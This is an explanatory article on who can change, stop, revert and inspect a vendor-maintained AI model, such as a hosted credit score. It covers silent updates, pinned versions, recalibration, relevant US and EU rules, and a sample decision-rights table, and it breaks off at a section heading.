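# Who controls a vendor-maintained AI model: recalibration, change approval, stopping, rollback and vendor access

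## What a firm buys when the vendor maintains the model

A vendor-maintained AI model is one that an organisation uses in its own decisions while another company supplies it, updates it and can often withdraw it. Banks buy credit scores on these terms, hospitals buy software that reads scans, and many companies build services on large language models (systems that read and produce text) running on a supplier's servers. Buyers get the upkeep along with the model, which is attractive to firms that can't build their own. Upstart (2024), an American company whose lending models more than 100 banks and credit unions use, told US bank regulators that the vast majority of financial institutions lack the data scientists to build such a product.

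The organisation that answers for the decisions may be unable to change the model, keep it from changing or stop it. In *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, technology executive Kostakis Bouzoukas writes that a supplier's update can alter how a company's product behaves even when the company has shipped no new code, and that the company and the supplier each hold some of the facts that would explain the change.

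### A lender and its score

A lender that makes personal loans might buy a default-risk score from another company. For each application, the lender's computers send the applicant's income, debts and credit record to the vendor, which returns the estimated probability that the applicant will default within two years. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 8 percent. This cut-off is called the decision threshold.

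The lender is the firm, meaning the organisation that uses the model in its own decisions or services (the EU's AI Act calls this the "deployer"). The vendor is the company that supplies and maintains the score. It rents servers from a cloud company and uses another developer's language model to sort the lines of an applicant's bank statement into categories such as wages, rent and gambling. The cloud company and the language model's developer are upstream suppliers, and the lender has no contract with either of them.

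An 8 percent threshold makes sense only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed default rates. Of every 100 borrowers who score 8 percent, about eight should default. Calibration is different from ranking, because a score can put borrowers in the right order from safest to riskiest and still overstate everyone's risk by a tenth. In Upstart's *2025 Annual Report*, chief executive Dave Girouard attributes the company's growth to models that get better at both, which he calls "separating and calibrating risk". Recalibration means adjusting the scores to match observed default rates again without retraining the whole model.

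Suppose the vendor offers version 4 of the score to replace version 3. A version is one fixed state of the model together with the settings that affect its output. The lender might begin with a shadow run, in which version 4 scores live applications beside version 3 but nobody acts on its scores. Someone who holds the decision right (the recorded authority to propose, approve, carry out or veto a given action on the model) then approves the switch. A change record lists the date, what changed, who changed it, who approved it and the test results that supported the approval. If version 4 turns out to cause the lender to refuse good borrowers, the lender needs a stop control, often called a kill switch, which ends the model's effect on live decisions. It also needs a fallback to replace the model, such as a few fixed rules or a loan officer with a spreadsheet. It may also want a rollback, which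 returns live decisions to version 3. How many of these steps the lender can take without asking the vendor depends largely on how the vendor delivers the model.

### Five ways to supply the same model

The loosest arrangement is a hosted model that the firm calls by an alias, a stable name that the vendor can point to a different version over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) used the release notes of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to trace one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented model releases in nineteen months. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI launched the alias chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and put new versions behind it on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August, while recommending a different model for production use throughout. A lender that obtained its credit scores through such an alias might approve an applicant on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday,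 with nothing in its own files to explain why. For a similar reason, *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software that calls language models, treats the use of an alias alone as a defect.

The usual remedy is a pinned version, which the firm calls by an identifier meant always to return the same model. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a guide for developers who use its Claude language models, Anthropic promises not to update the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or the configuration behind an existing identifier. A firm cannot reliably tell from a name whether it is pinned. For example, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version. Abraham and Bucknall list claude-sonnet-4-6 among the aliases in one passage and describe its whole generation as fixed in another.

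A pinned version also expires. Microsoft's *Working with models* describes three settings for customers of Azure OpenAI, the company's hosting service for OpenAI's models. Under the first, the customer's deployment moves to each new default version within two weeks. Under the second, which applies unless the customer changes it, the deployment keeps its version until Microsoft retires that version, then moves to the current default. Under the third, "NoAutoUpgrade", the deployment never moves and stops working on the retirement date. The lender can therefore choose between a score it may never have tested and no score at all, but it doesn't choose the date. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer with a pinned version of GPT-5 mini in production quoted a notice that access would end on 10 December 2026, and had to ask whether the undated name gpt-5-mini would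 still work after that date.

When the model sits inside a larger software product, the firm may never see a model identifier. The lender might buy a loan-processing package in which the risk score is one feature among fifty. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* details three changes to one such product, a programming assistant. On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the assistant does before it answers. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug made the software clear it again on every later turn. On 16 April it added a limit on output length to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from that instruction, but a broader set later found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed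 the instruction on 20 April. The changes did not affect customers who called the same models directly through the programming interface (API). Users of the assistant could raise the reasoning setting themselves, though most left it at the new default, but they needed Anthropic to fix the other two problems.

With installed software, the model runs on the lender's machines and the vendor has a channel for updates. The lender can block that channel and keep the old installer, which gives it crude control over updates. It should first find out whether the software checks a licence online, because a vendor can use such a check to stop the program remotely.

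A static copy of the model in an isolated network has no connection to the vendor that the firm would need to block. Someone carries the files in, and the model changes only when someone at the firm loads a new copy. The drawback is that no repairs arrive either. Borrowers and the economy change while the model stays the same, so the lender has to monitor the calibration and correct it with its own staff. Many lenders went to a vendor because they were short of such staff.

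| Arrangement | Who can change it | Who can stop it | Who can revert it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, called by alias | Vendor, by re-pointing the name | Vendor for all customers; firm for its own calls | Vendor; firm only if the old version still has its own identifier | Vendor; firm sees inputs and outputs |
| Hosted, pinned version | Vendor, though it promises to leave the weights alone; firm picks the version | Vendor, at retirement or before; firm for its own calls | Firm, among versions the vendor still serves | Vendor; firm sees inputs, outputs and an identifier it usually cannot verify |
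| Embedded in a larger product | Vendor, and the upstream supplier of the model | Vendor; firm, if the feature has an off switch or the firm can do without the product | Vendor | Vendor in part, upstream supplier in part; firm often sees only the product's results |
| Installed, vendor updates it | Vendor, unless the firm blocks updates | Firm; vendor too, if the software checks a licence online | Firm, if it kept the old copy and the copy still runs | Firm can examine files and logs, unless the vendor encrypts them |
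| Static copy, isolated network | Firm, by loading a new copy | Firm | Firm, from stored copies | Firm, as far as the file format and its own skills allow |

The table shows only what is technically possible. For pinned versions, for instance, only the vendor's promise keeps the weights fixed. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a way for outsiders to confirm that the model answering a call is the one the vendor evaluated, and found none at any of nine developers. Replicate, a hosting company, comes closest to an exception. It labels each version with a hash, a string computed from the content, so a customer who records the hash can check later that nothing has changed.

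Traditional credit scores show that a vendor can maintain a model without deciding when its customers adopt updates. VantageScore, which produces one such score, tells consumers that a new version matters only when a lender adopts it, and that lenders take a long time to do so. In American mortgages, a third party fixed the version. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big mortgage buyers. Its *Credit Scores* explains that for decades, loans sold to them needed a score from a single model, Classic FICO, wherever one was available. The agency is now letting lenders choose between that model and VantageScore 4.0. AI lending works differently. Girouard writes that Upstart updates its model throughout the year, and Upstart (2020), an earlier application to a US regulator, explains that all its lenders share one underwriting model, which learns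 from every loan on the platform. A lender that wanted to keep an older version would need the vendor to keep a separate copy for it.

### What can change while the name stays the same

Retraining, which is what most people mean by a new model, changes the weights. The vendor can also change the numerical precision, roughly the number of digits the computer uses to store and multiply the weights. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run and can alter its answers. Abraham and Bucknall found the hosting company Together AI serving the model gpt-oss-120b in a format it named, while its competitor Groq served the same weights at a precision it did not disclose. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two small faults that arose without any change to the weights. In the first, two steps of a calculation ran at different precision, gave different results for which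 word was most probable, and sometimes dropped the best candidate altogether. In August 2025 the company rewrote that code to fix the mismatch, and the rewrite exposed the second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words.

Besides the weights, a model's behaviour depends on the system prompt, the filters that block certain inputs or outputs, the retrieval step that looks up documents for the model, and the routing that decides which server handles a request. In the same postmortem, Anthropic reports that from 5 August it sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long texts by mistake. The error affected 0.8 percent of requests until a routine rebalancing of traffic increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. A model sold under one name can also behave differently depending on where a firm buys it, because Microsoft's service applies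 content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

Improvements can disrupt a firm as much as faults do. On 13 March 2026 OpenAI repaired the component that reads images for GPT-5.4, and told customers that some uses might improve and that they didn't need to do anything. If the language model that sorts bank statements for the lender's vendor had a similar repair, it might begin to detect gambling payments it used to miss. Some applicants' scores would then rise, and the lender, using the same 8 percent threshold, would refuse people it would have accepted the week before.

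The threshold is a separate layer. In Upstart's programme, lenders set the outer limits, including the maximum target loss rate, the minimum credit score and the maximum debt-to-income ratio. In an embedded product, the vendor may supply a default threshold. A model update can change who is refused even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 8 percent, and version 4 ranks applicants exactly as version 3 did but returns scores a tenth higher. An applicant who used to score 7.5 percent now scores 8.25 percent and is refused. So is everyone else whose old score was between about 7.3 and 8 percent, although the lender has not changed its credit policy.

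A model's results also depend on the data that feed it and, in other trades, on equipment. A hospital that replaces a scanner, for example, changes the images its software reads. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that coding errors at the credit bureau Equifax had sent lenders wrong scores for several hundred thousand people. National Mortgage News' *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors* reports that more than 600,000 people's scores came out at least 10 points too low, 139,000 of them by 25 points or more. A risk model that used those scores would have misjudged the applicants even if the model itself had not changed. In its order against Equifax, CFPB (2025) also found that the company had not meaningfully audited or tested the bankruptcy records it bought from its own supplier.

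Accurate inputs can have a similar effect. In the summer of 2025 Upstart's model responded to signs of economic stress by approving fewer people, and the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9 to 20.6 percent in one quarter. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that Girouard said the model was "overreacting". He added that he preferred this to a model that reacts too little. The company attributed the episode partly to real economic volatility and partly to the model's design. A firm that watched only for new version numbers could have missed the change.

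A contract might require thirty days' notice before the vendor changes "the model". If that means the trained weights, the clause covers retraining but not a new prompt for the bank-statement reader, a different router, lower precision or a fault at the credit bureau. Abraham and Bucknall see the same gap in regulation, which concentrates on the weights while many changes happen around them. They define a silent update as a change to behaviour or to the system that nobody discloses against a specific named version and date, so an undisclosed change to a filter counts even when the weights stay fixed. A contract can close much of the gap by defining "version" to include every setting that affects the output and naming the components: prompts, filters, retrieval, routing, precision and thresholds. Input data need a separate clause, since the vendor may learn of a fault at the credit bureau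 no sooner than the lender does.

### Responsibility, right and ability

When a lender claims to control its credit model, it may mean that it has legal responsibility for the decisions, a contractual right to demand or forbid an action, or the technical ability to carry out the action with its staff's current access. A lender can have any one of these without the others.

A bank keeps its legal duties when it hires another company to do the work, as Upstart itself told the regulators. So a lender still has to justify each refusal when it calls a hosted score by alias, under standard terms that let the vendor update at will. The lender can stop sending applications to the vendor, but it has neither the right nor the means to undo an update.

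A right without the other two is rarer, but an investor who buys the lender's loans may have one. The purchase agreement might require that every loan come from version 3 of the score, as the mortgage buyers insisted on Classic FICO. The investor refuses no applicants, so it does not answer for the refusals, and it has no login at the vendor. The lender may be in nearly the same position if its contract promises a return to the previous version within four hours, but only vendor engineers can carry it out and they cannot be reached on a Saturday. Bouzoukas, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog, would call that dependency "not yet controlled", since his test is whether the company gets notice in time to test a change and can roll it back quickly.

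The cloud company that rents servers to the vendor has only the ability to stop the lender's decisions, by switching off the machines that run the score. It has no contract with the lender and does not decide who gets a loan. A former contractor of the vendor whose login still works is in a similar position, though that login should have been disabled.

Upstart's letter to the regulators shows why the word "control" needs care. The company writes that its reports enable banks "to remain in full control of the program at all times", but the arrangement it describes gives them substantial control over the lending programme and much less over the model. The banks set the limits on who may borrow and at what price, and they can review and approve key policies and procedures. They also receive test results, daily loan files and access to an annual validation by an outside firm. Upstart runs the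 shared model and enhances it under its own change-management policy, which covers how it informs the banks. The letter is also a vendor's account of its own product, addressed to the agencies that supervise its customers. A bank that relied on it would still need to find out whether it could keep the model at last month's version, and who would have to do it.

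## Who answers for the model in law and supervision

A firm that makes decisions with a model is nearly always legally responsible for those decisions, whoever built or maintains the model. Legal systems differ much more in the control they expect the firm to have. American bank supervisors ask a bank to understand and monitor a vendor's model. EU law requires financial firms to hold certain rights against their technology suppliers, and American securities law requires a broker to manage certain controls itself. In medicine, by contrast, a hospital that alters a device can take on the manufacturer's duties.

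### American banking

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which share federal supervision of American banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The new guidance, which bankers call SR 26-2, covers vendors' products in two paragraphs (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

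The agencies accept that a bank may not receive the code, data or method behind a vendor's model, but hold that the principles of model risk management still apply. They consider it sound practice for the bank to validate the model, in-house or through an outside party, by testing its reliability and limits, and to learn how the vendor designed it and with what data. The bank then monitors the model and compares its outputs with real outcomes, such as defaults. It can use the results to support adjusting the output, for example by recalibration.

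A bank could do all of this with a hosted score that it cannot freeze or roll back. The two paragraphs don't cover who approves a vendor's update or what the bank should do if the vendor withdraws the model.

SR 26-2 does not bind anyone either. The agencies write that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's covering letter, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), is slightly narrower, saying that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism. A footnote in SR 26-2 also keeps open supervisory action over violations of law and over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner can't fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance on a vendor's score, but can act if the neglect leads to unlawful refusals or amounts to unsafe banking.

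The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the new and earlier guidance, gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion. Smaller banks are probably the most likely to rent a model, but the new guidance applies to them mainly if they have significant exposure to model risk, for example because they use many models or complex ones.

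OCC (2011) asked for much more than SR 26-2 does. It told banks to have contingency plans for losing a vendor's model or the vendor's support for it, and to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the contract ended or the vendor went out of business. SR 26-2 omits both pieces of advice. Its closest equivalent is a general remark that documentation can help operations continue.

Other passages on control were also removed. Under the old text, banks were to let only approved parties alter a model's code and to log every change so that auditors could check it. Risk-control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and recalibrations were to be independently reviewed. Banks were also to require evidence from the vendor of how it had developed the product. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the covering letter, called for a review of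 every model at least once a year.

Orrick reports that, according to industry feedback and the OCC's own recent comments, the 2011 text had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially for community banks. The agencies explained the revision in those general terms, so they seem to have cut the contingency advice as part of an overall shortening, not because they changed their minds about vendors. A bank would be unwise to drop its own contingency plan because of the omission.

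Some of the lost advice survives in a more general form in the agencies' June 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, which covers suppliers of every kind. The agencies state that using a third party does not diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely and within the law. They suggest that a bank negotiating a contract consider audit rights, continuity plans, the supplier's subcontractors and the terms for ending the relationship, and that it plan how to move the activity elsewhere or bring it in-house. For purchased software they mention escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it if, say, the vendor becomes insolvent. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, tells banks that the 2023 guidance still governs the models they rent, even after the April 2026 text. But SR 26-2 has its own passage on vendors, so a bank with a rented score needs to read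 both.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose controls through its general risk management. SR 26-2 can therefore cover only some of the models used in a bank's loan decision. It covers the default-risk score but not the language model that sorts applicants' bank statements for the vendor.

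The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published by the consultancy CRA on 9 July, still described that request as planned. The FDIC has issued a request of its own, but it concerns the agency's examinations of banks' IT systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

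On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, issued a framework (OCC 2026) for examiners who assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence", a label that federal agencies now apply to AI under an executive order of October 2026. The framework addresses control more directly than SR 26-2 does. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), one consideration is whether the people who oversee a system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Steptoe adds that the OCC recognises a weakness in validating a model only once, since updates, prompts or third-party modifications can later change its behaviour. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists vendors' changes to AI functions among the topics, along with notice of incidents and contractual responsibility for errors. The framework is especially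 relevant to lenders because the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the most critical of four tiers, as Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports.

The framework creates no new duties, so a bank cannot fail it as such. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that most of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Any influence will come through examiners' questions, and Mayer Brown, a law firm that negotiates vendor contracts, warns vendors that customers may compare their terms with what a bank has to show an examiner. Some of those questions came before the framework. In October 2026, the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, said the three agencies were asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems.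 State examiners may ask nonbank lenders similar questions. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, an institution that says it uses no AI could still have to produce its vendor inventory and records of recent platform changes, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update.

### The AI Act: provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer. In the lending example, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness.

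Most of those duties fall on the provider. It must manage the system's risks, document how the system works, and assess whether it complies with the Act before selling it. Afterwards, the provider must monitor the system in use and correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if it no longer complies. A later change that counts as a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties in using the system. The lender must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act separately requires the system to be designed so that these people can stop it. Where the lender controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls. If it has reason to think that using the system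 as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities.

Under Article 26, the lender has to be able to stop using the score. The article gives it no right to refuse version 4 or keep version 3, so it would need a contract that grants either right.

A firm that changes a system can become its provider under Article 25. A lender becomes the provider, for example, if it puts its own name on the vendor's high-risk score, though the two companies can agree to allocate the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the score, which means making a change that the vendor's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the score on the lender's own borrowers could count as a substantial modification.

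Firms are most likely to overlook the remaining case, in which the system need not change. A lender that uses a general-purpose chatbot to decide who is creditworthy has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it never changes the weights. The original provider must then cooperate, supplying information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

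This scheme does not clearly cover every kind of recalibration. A lender that moves a threshold within the range the vendor's instructions allow is only using the system. If a lender writes its own correction to the scores, its position is less certain and depends partly on what changes the vendor foresaw. It would help the lender to have the vendor cover local recalibration in its assessment and instructions before anyone needs it.

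Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The developer of the language model that reads the bank statements would owe this help to the vendor. The lender is not a party to that agreement, so it would have to ask the vendor for anything it wanted under the agreement.

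None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a vendor's update could bring an old score under the Act. Once the duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

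### DORA: rights against the supplier

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It covers digital and data services that a firm buys on a continuing basis, which seem to include hosted credit scores. Under Article 28, the firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and be able to end one in certain circumstances, such as after a serious breach or a material change that could alter how the service performs.

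DORA sets further requirements if the service supports a critical or important function, as a score that decides most of a bank's loans probably would. The bank then needs a documented and tested exit plan that identifies an alternative, either another supplier or bringing the work in-house, and shows how the bank could leave without disrupting its business. These requirements are law in the EU, and they are stricter than the similar advice that American regulators dropped in April 2026.

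Article 29 requires the bank to consider, before signing, how easily it could replace the vendor and what risks a long chain of subcontractors brings. Article 30 lists what the contract must contain. A contract for a critical function must include precise performance targets, rights of access, inspection and audit, and a transition period in which the vendor keeps the service running while the bank moves away. The vendor must also report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels.

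That reporting duty depends on what the service levels measure. If the contract sets targets only for uptime and response time, a new version that runs without interruption but returns scores 10% higher may not breach it. The bank can close this gap by adding calibration to the targets. DORA still gives the bank no veto over an update and no right to the previous version. It does much more than SR 26-2 to help the bank inspect or leave a vendor, but leaving is a slow way to deal with a bad update.

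### Securities trading: the broker holds the controls

Under Article 4 of EU Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm with bought or outsourced software or hardware remains "fully responsible" for its duties under the regulation. It must also have enough knowledge and documentation to comply with them. Better Regulation's *IT outsourcing and procurement* reproduces the article as it has stood since January 2018, and *General Organisational Requirements*, the copy that the UK kept after leaving the EU, has the same wording.

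Article 4 does not define how much knowledge is sufficient. A firm that can't find out what its vendor changed last night would struggle to show that it knows enough. But the article does not stop the vendor from making the change. The regulation's stricter requirements, such as a kill function for cancelling orders, are in other articles.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was stricter about who holds the controls when it adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading venue. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the market if it would breach a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the SEC's release in the Federal Register, places these systems under the broker's "direct and exclusive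 control", with limited exceptions.

The phrase applies to the risk controls, not to the algorithm that generates the orders. Paragraph (d) of the rule, as reproduced by Nasdaq, refers to "financial and regulatory risk management controls and supervisory procedures". A customer's trading program can come from any software company and change every day, but the broker has to control the checks between that program and the market.

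The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give the staff's views and are not rules, allow the broker to use control tools from an exchange or another supplier independent of the customer instead of building its own. The broker must investigate whether the tools work and may not simply rely on the supplier's assurances, even if the supplier is an exchange.

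Suppose a broker rents such a tool and sets one customer's limit at $10 million, and the customer's program starts sending strange orders. To meet the staff's test, the broker must be able to watch the control directly and lower the limit in real time, without sending a ticket to the vendor's help desk and waiting. The broker must also have the "exclusive ability" to adjust the limit, so nobody else, not even an affiliated company, may be able to change it. On that wording, a contract that forbids the vendor's engineers to change the limit would not be enough if their logins still let them do it.

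A broker that uses separate tools for separate markets must coordinate them, since a customer could otherwise exceed the total limit while staying under the limit for each market. At least once a year, the broker reviews how well the whole arrangement works, and its chief executive certifies that it complies. The broker can assign specified regulatory controls by written contract to a customer that is also a broker-dealer and is better placed to apply them because it knows the final customer. Even then, the broker with market access remains ultimately responsible.

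No rule of this kind governs consumer lending, but a lender can apply the same test to its own arrangements. If the 8 percent threshold sits on the lender's server, and only the lender's staff can change it or divert applications to a loan officer, the lender has direct and exclusive control over how the score affects applicants, even though the vendor runs the model. If the threshold is a setting inside the vendor's product and a vendor engineer can edit it, the lender fails the test regardless of the contract terms.

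### Medicine: the manufacturer's device

In medicine, the manufacturer holds the authorisation, and this limits what the user may do. A company that sells scan-reading software in the United States usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorised a plan for that change. A hospital that significantly changes a device's performance, safety specifications or intended use risks becoming what the FDA calls a remanufacturer, with regulatory duties of its own.

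European law is similar. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Article 5 lets hospitals make devices for their own use if, among other conditions, they justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs.

The adjustment that SR 26-2 treats as ordinary practice for a bank could therefore make a hospital a manufacturer. Suppose a cancer-detection program overstates risk by a tenth at one hospital because of the scanners there. The radiologists can allow for this when they read the scans. They can also use any threshold settings the manufacturer provides, report the fault, or read scans without the program. Before the hospital's programmers adjust the scores, they must find out whether doing so would create a new device.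 The hospital is still responsible for the care it gives, but the law doesn't require it to repair the software and discourages it from doing so.

### Responsibility without ability

| Rule | Who answers | Control demanded of the firm | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US banks, conventional models) | Bank | Understand, validate and monitor the vendor's model | None of its own; other law still binds |
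| 2023 guidance on third parties (US banks) | Bank | Consider audit, continuity and exit terms | Guidance |
| OCC framework of November 2026 (generative and agentic AI) | Bank | Examiners may look at staff's practical ability to intervene | None; an aid for examiners |
| AI Act, Articles 25 and 26 | Provider for the system, deployer for its use | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, suspend use if there is a risk | Binding, with fines; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
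| DORA, Articles 28 to 30 | Financial firm | Rights to audit and terminate; a tested exit plan for critical functions | Binding since January 2025 |
| Regulation 2017/589, Article 4 | Investment firm | Sufficient knowledge and documentation | Binding in the EU; same wording in the UK |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Broker or dealer with market access | Monitor the risk controls directly and alone adjust them in real time | Binding |
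| Medical device law (US and EU) | Manufacturer for the device, hospital for care | Use the device as authorised; altering it may bring a manufacturer's duties | Binding |

A lender has some choice about its exposure to a vendor's changes, even those it can neither see nor prevent. It chose the vendor, it could have turned down a contract that allows updates without notice, and it can send new applications to a loan officer instead. A refused applicant has none of these choices and may not even know the vendor's name. If the lender could shift responsibility to the vendor, the applicant would have to pursue a company they had never dealt with. The lender's objection that it is unfair to answer for such changes has some force where the vendor offers only standard terms and has few rivals.

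The objection that such responsibility is ineffective is harder to answer. Liability changes conduct only if the liable party can reduce the risk. A large bank can bargain for notice of changes and a way to return to the previous version, and a vendor that wants its business has a reason to agree. A small credit union with the same liability must accept the standard terms or go without the model, and it will most likely respond by sending the vendor a questionnaire and leaving the answers unread. It is unclear how often liability gets firms better terms in practice. SR 26-2 gives small banks little to bargain with, since a vendor can point out that the guidance is not binding and was written with larger banks in mind.

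The AI Act and medical device law place duties on the company that can change the system. This helps, but a lender can't tell from a vendor's general assessment whether the score is well calibrated for its own borrowers. Only someone with the lender's repayment records can check that.

Rule 15c3-5 removes the mismatch for the controls it covers, because a broker that cannot apply them may not send orders to the market. This works because order limits are simple enough for a broker to run without understanding the algorithm that generates the orders. Lenders can set simple limits too, as the banks in Upstart's programme do. Such limits catch gross errors but miss subtle ones, such as version 4 returning scores a tenth higher, which would not trigger a cap on loan size.

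Requiring exclusive control of the model itself would catch more cases, but it would also exclude most lenders that rent one. It would be fairer to require the firm to keep control of what it can run alone, including the threshold and the power to stop using the score, and to refuse contracts that leave it uninformed of changes. Only the vendor can restore an earlier version of a hosted model, so the vendor has to bear the duty to do so. Where no statute imposes that duty, the firm has to get it into the contract.

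## Deciding who may change, stop and restart the model

Before a lender negotiates with the vendor of its credit-scoring model, it has to decide which actions on the model it wants a say in and which of its staff will have that say. A decision-rights table records these choices, with a row for each action and columns for who proposes it, who approves it, who carries it out, who may veto it, and who must be told about it and how soon.

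### A table for the lender

It is easiest to start with the column for who carries out the action, because that is a question of fact. Somebody holds the login or controls the setting that makes the change, and the lender can ask that person to demonstrate it. The approver comes next. Each cell should name a post rather than a department, so that somebody knows the request is theirs. Vetoes should be few, because each one adds a person the others have to reach. The time limits depend on how fast harm builds up, so a lender that decides 200 applications a day needs shorter limits than one that decides ten a week.

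The table below suits a lender that calls a pinned version of a hosted score and keeps the 8 percent threshold on its own server. The model owner runs the score day to day. The risk head checks models and does not report to the model owner. The credit head sets lending policy, the security head controls access to systems, and the duty manager is in charge of loan decisions on the current shift. The vendor has a release manager and a duty engineer available at all hours. The times in the table are starting points for negotiation.

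| Action | Proposes | Approves | Carries out | May veto | Must be told | Within what time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Model owner or vendor | Risk head | Lender on its own server; vendor inside the score | Credit head | Duty manager, vendor | 5 working days before |
| Move the threshold | Model owner | Credit head | Lender's staff | Risk head | Duty manager | 1 working day before |
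| Retrain | Vendor | Release manager | Vendor | Risk head, over use of the lender's data | Model owner | 30 days before training starts |
| Replace the model | Vendor or model owner | Risk head | Model owner, by changing the identifier | Credit head | Model owner, then duty manager | 90 days before; 5 working days before |
| Change prompts or filters | Vendor | Model owner | Vendor | Risk head | Duty manager | 30 days before |
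| Apply a security patch | Vendor | Release manager | Vendor | Nobody | Duty manager, security head | Before release; details within 24 hours |
| Stop | Anyone | Duty manager or duty engineer, alone | Whoever approved it | Nobody | Risk head, credit head, the other company | 15 minutes after |
| Restart | Model owner | Risk head | Duty manager | Release manager, for a stated safety reason | Credit head, vendor | Before the restart |
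| Revert | Duty manager or model owner | Model owner, to the last approved version | Lender, by identifier; otherwise vendor, within 4 hours | Release manager, if the old version has a security hole | Risk head, vendor | 1 hour after |
| Grant vendor access to the lender's systems | Vendor | Security head | Lender's IT staff | Risk head | Model owner | Before access begins |

The credit head can veto a recalibration because it changes who gets a loan, just as a new threshold does. If a correction lowers every score by a tenth, applicants who used to score almost 8.9 percent now score just under the 8 percent threshold and qualify. The credit head may welcome the extra lending or want to lower the threshold on the same day, but should know about the change beforehand rather than learn of it from next month's figures.

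Retraining and replacement have separate rows because only replacement affects applicants. The vendor may train whatever it likes, provided it has permission to use any repayment records it takes from the lender. The lender's approval matters when the new version is about to score real people. If the vendor retrains a single shared model in place, as Upstart does, the lender has no later chance to approve the change, so it has to seek a say in the retraining itself.

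Vendors will probably object most to needing approval for changes to prompts and filters, which they may want to adjust every week. The model owner could agree to waive approval whenever the model gives a set of stored applications the same scores before and after the change. The security head decides on vendor access because the model owner, who wants faults repaired quickly, is the person most likely to hand over a login.

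### Why stopping needs less authority than restarting

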